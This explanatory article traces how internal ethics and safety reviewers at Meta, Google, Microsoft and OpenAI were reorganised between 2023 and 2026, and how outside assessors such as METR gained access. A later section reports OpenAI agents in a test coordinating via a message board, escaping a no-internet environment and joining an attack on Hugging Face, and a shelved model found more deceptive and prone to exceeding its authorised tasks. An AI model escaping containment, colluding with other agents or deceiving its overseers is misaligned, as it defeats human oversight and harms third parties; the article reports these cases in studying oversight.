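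The estimate would be sound only if the two groups of products would have changed in the same way without the cuts. They might not have at Microsoft, because the ethics team had been concentrating on the OpenAI-based products that executives were in the biggest hurry to release. Its former members may also have improved products in the comparison group after their transfers.

Counting the problems that become public would be a misleading measure of harm, because closing an ethics team removes some of the people who find them. Twitter's META team published evidence of bias in the company's own algorithms. After the team closed, reports of bias might have become rarer even if the algorithms had got worse. Researchers could avoid this by running the same test on each version of a product. For Image Creator, they could enter the same list of artists' names each time and ask independent judges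 to compare the results with the artists' real work.

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies could internally measure how often an update exceeds a set limit for bias and is still approved. If this rate rose after a cut but did not rise in the comparison group, that would be strong evidence that the check had weakened. Companies would have to supply the records, and to have started keeping them before they closed the team.

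## Who can delay or stop an AI release now?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a new model shortly before its planned release because it fell short in the company's own safety tests. There is no record of any ethics team in the 2023 reports getting a release shelved in this way. OpenAI now requires a review before each release. This gives its reviewers a formal role that the earlier teams usually lacked, but they still work for the company whose products they judge. Outside assessors are more independent, but their power appears to come mainly from what they can publish.

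| Reviewers | Employer | What they examine | Power over a release | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics teams of 2023 | The company | Bias and other harm to users or outsiders | Advice, usually without a veto | Rare, except at Twitter |
| Meta's product reviewers | Meta, which planned to automate most of the work | Privacy, harm to minors, misleading or toxic content | Approval before launch | None known |
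| Google's AI responsibility team | Google's global affairs division | Weapons risks, psychological effects of chatbots | None reported | Unclear |
| OpenAI's internal reviewers | OpenAI | Deception, unauthorised actions and other risks | Required review before release | Within OpenAI's confidentiality rules |
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit | Risks from Anthropic's models | None reported | Yes, with narrow redactions |
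| Four assessors at OpenAI | Their own organisations | An agreed scope for each | None reported | Yes, with redactions and possible delays |

### Meta

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 but kept a separate Responsible AI team, whose job was to prevent harm from the company's AI products. Some members of that team lost their jobs early in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. That November, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the rest. Most joined the generative AI team, which Meta had formed in February to develop products. The others went to the division that builds the tools for developing and running AI, according to the business news site Verdict.

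Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, said the responsible-AI team's former members would keep supporting that work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. Kashyap Kompella, who runs an analyst firm, told TechTarget that a company that moved its ethics staff closer to its engineers still needed a separate group to oversee risk and legal compliance. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University guessed that Meta expected to need lawyers more than ethicists because governments were preparing to regulate AI.

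Meta kept a chief ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, through both closures. She held the post from November 2021 to August 2025, according to *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026). A senior title is therefore a poor guide to how many people examine a company's products.

Another group at Meta had more direct influence on releases. Before launching a feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, reviewers considered whether it could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. People did almost all of this work until 2025. That year, the US broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of the assessments. Software would approve most changes, including critical updates to Meta's algorithms, according to NPR's report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), carried by Connecticut Public.

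Meta replied that people would still deal with "novel and complex" questions. Zvika Krieger, who led Responsible Innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that the company did not mainly judge them on privacy, according to the business news site TechRound. His objection matters because an automated reviewer probably has to rely on the product team's own description of a feature, which will leave out any risk the team has missed.

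Meta cannot simply abolish its privacy reviews. Since 2012, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, has required the company to review product updates for privacy, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. Meta said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme. The agreement makes the reviews harder to eliminate than an ethics team, but it evidently did not stop Meta from planning to automate most of the work.

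Meta has also handed more content moderation to AI, and staff complained to the Guardian in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" remained, some half their former size. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's reply that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts may be accurate, because average performance can improve while decisions about difficult or non-English posts get worse. But moderators judge what users have already posted, so Meta's figures are not evidence that software can predict the harm a new product will do.

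### Google and Microsoft

Google has reorganised its reviewers several times since 2023. Its Responsible Innovation team checked new projects against the company's AI Principles and completed more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to a summary of Wired's reporting by the news service OODA Loop. The total does not show how many products the reviewers changed or stopped. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left her post as its leader in January 2024. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, within its global affairs division.

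In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that other responsible-AI staff would move from the research division to Google DeepMind, which develops the company's Gemini models. He wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also said that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features. Such requirements could be a strong internal check if a feature that fails them cannot launch, but Pichai did not list them.

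In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. These staff test models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and study the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September.

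Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* that staff told their managers the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products".

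Google's two explanations are hard to reconcile. In 2024 it wanted reviewers near the people who built the models, and in 2026 it wanted them near other reviewers. The second arrangement has an advantage, since staff outside DeepMind do not report to managers who need to release Gemini on time. But global affairs has to defend Google before governments, so its managers have their own reasons to dislike an embarrassing finding.

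The concern about access is more persuasive. A reviewer who does not know that developers are giving a model a new ability will not think to test that ability. The transfer is well established, since the Journal saw the internal email announcing it and Google did not dispute it, but its effect on the team's work is still a prediction.

The transfer may have had little to do with safety. Earlier that month, three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was absorbing the laboratory into the rest of the company. Google had not appointed a successor to Demis Hassabis as DeepMind's chief executive. Moving the responsibility team fits that wider reorganisation. But a reorganisation done for other reasons can still cut reviewers off from the people they need to question.

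Microsoft's count of its responsible-AI "community", taken at the end of 2023, is too old to show who reviews its current models.

### OpenAI

OpenAI hired Bakalar from Meta as its head of ethics in August 2025, and she left in July 2026. She worked on the ethics of model development, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did not plan to replace her directly.

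OpenAI thanked Bakalar and said that several research teams dealt with ethics as they built models, so it did not belong to one person or team. Microsoft and Meta had defended their own reorganisations in much the same way. Nothing suggests that Bakalar could stop a product, so OpenAI probably lost expertise more than control when she left.

Bakalar's departure was one of several prominent ones within weeks, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Ramesh also named Johannes Heidecke, who had led the Safety Systems team. His job was probably closer to release decisions than hers.

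OpenAI had an urgent reason to tighten its controls that summer. During a test, about 1,200 of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, set up a message board to exchange information. Some escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Blueprint for Free Speech reported that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

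In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

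OpenAI gave up a planned release in a competitive market because of what its own staff had found, which is much stronger evidence of an internal check than a policy or a headcount. The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so the company lost only weeks. A single case cannot show what OpenAI would do if the delay were longer or the fault less obvious.

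Under the rules OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In principle, a safety case requires developers to show why a release is acceptable, whereas Microsoft's ethics staff had to convince a product team that Image Creator would harm artists. The method works only if someone is willing to reject a weak argument. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, as one would expect if the reviews have some force.

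However, a formal review depends on staff who feel able to report bad news. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

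Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He considered talking to METR part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two sides may partly be describing the same events, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a real safety concern. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissal was fair without the investigation's evidence. The remaining reviewers now know that a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator can end in dismissal. The effect on colleagues does not depend entirely on who was right, as was also the case with Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in 2020.

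### Outside assessors

An external assessor does not have to fear losing a job at the company it assesses. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

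The comparison with banks somewhat overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR has no such legal power and has access because Anthropic granted it. Still, employee-like access should help with a problem that worried Google's staff, because assessors who can see what developers are doing know better what to test.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The scope matters as much as the right to publish, because an assessor allowed to examine only deception may have nothing to report about bias.

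An assessor's findings may also come out after the model does. If an assessor finds a serious fault on 1 March and agrees to the company's request to delay publication for 30 days, and the company releases the model on 10 March as planned, people will use it for three weeks before they learn about the fault. The report may still embarrass the company into fixing the model, and the prospect of embarrassment may make managers more careful beforehand, but the company still decides whether to release it.

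In theory, government reviewers could have more authority. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its AI for federal review. Meta was then the only major US developer holding out, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months earlier, Meta had called reliability, security and user protections more important than ever in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. Meta's ability to hold out suggests that the federal reviews were voluntary at the time, and reviewers can't block a company's releases if the company can refuse the review.

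### Disobedient models and harmful products

Much of this new work tests whether models are dangerous or disobedient. OpenAI's tests found deception and a tendency to go beyond instructions, and Google's team checks whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The teams in the 2023 reports mostly studied bias and harm to people.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. In Microsoft's tests, Bing Image Creator copied living artists' styles on request. An image generator that does this is obeying its user, so making it more obedient would not help the artist. Adding a hundred staff to test for deception would not help either, because copying on request is not deceptive.

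The two fields overlap. A model that deceives its users harms them directly, and some of Google's 90 staff study how chatbots affect people's minds. Those staff are among the closest successors to the teams of 2023, so their transfer away from the model's developers is a reason to worry. Bakalar's work on how people interact with AI and Meta's human reviews of harm to minors were also close to what the earlier teams did.

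Bias is particularly easy to miss in a test of a model's obedience because each answer may look acceptable by itself. Reviewers can find it only by comparing results across groups of people, as Twitter's team did.
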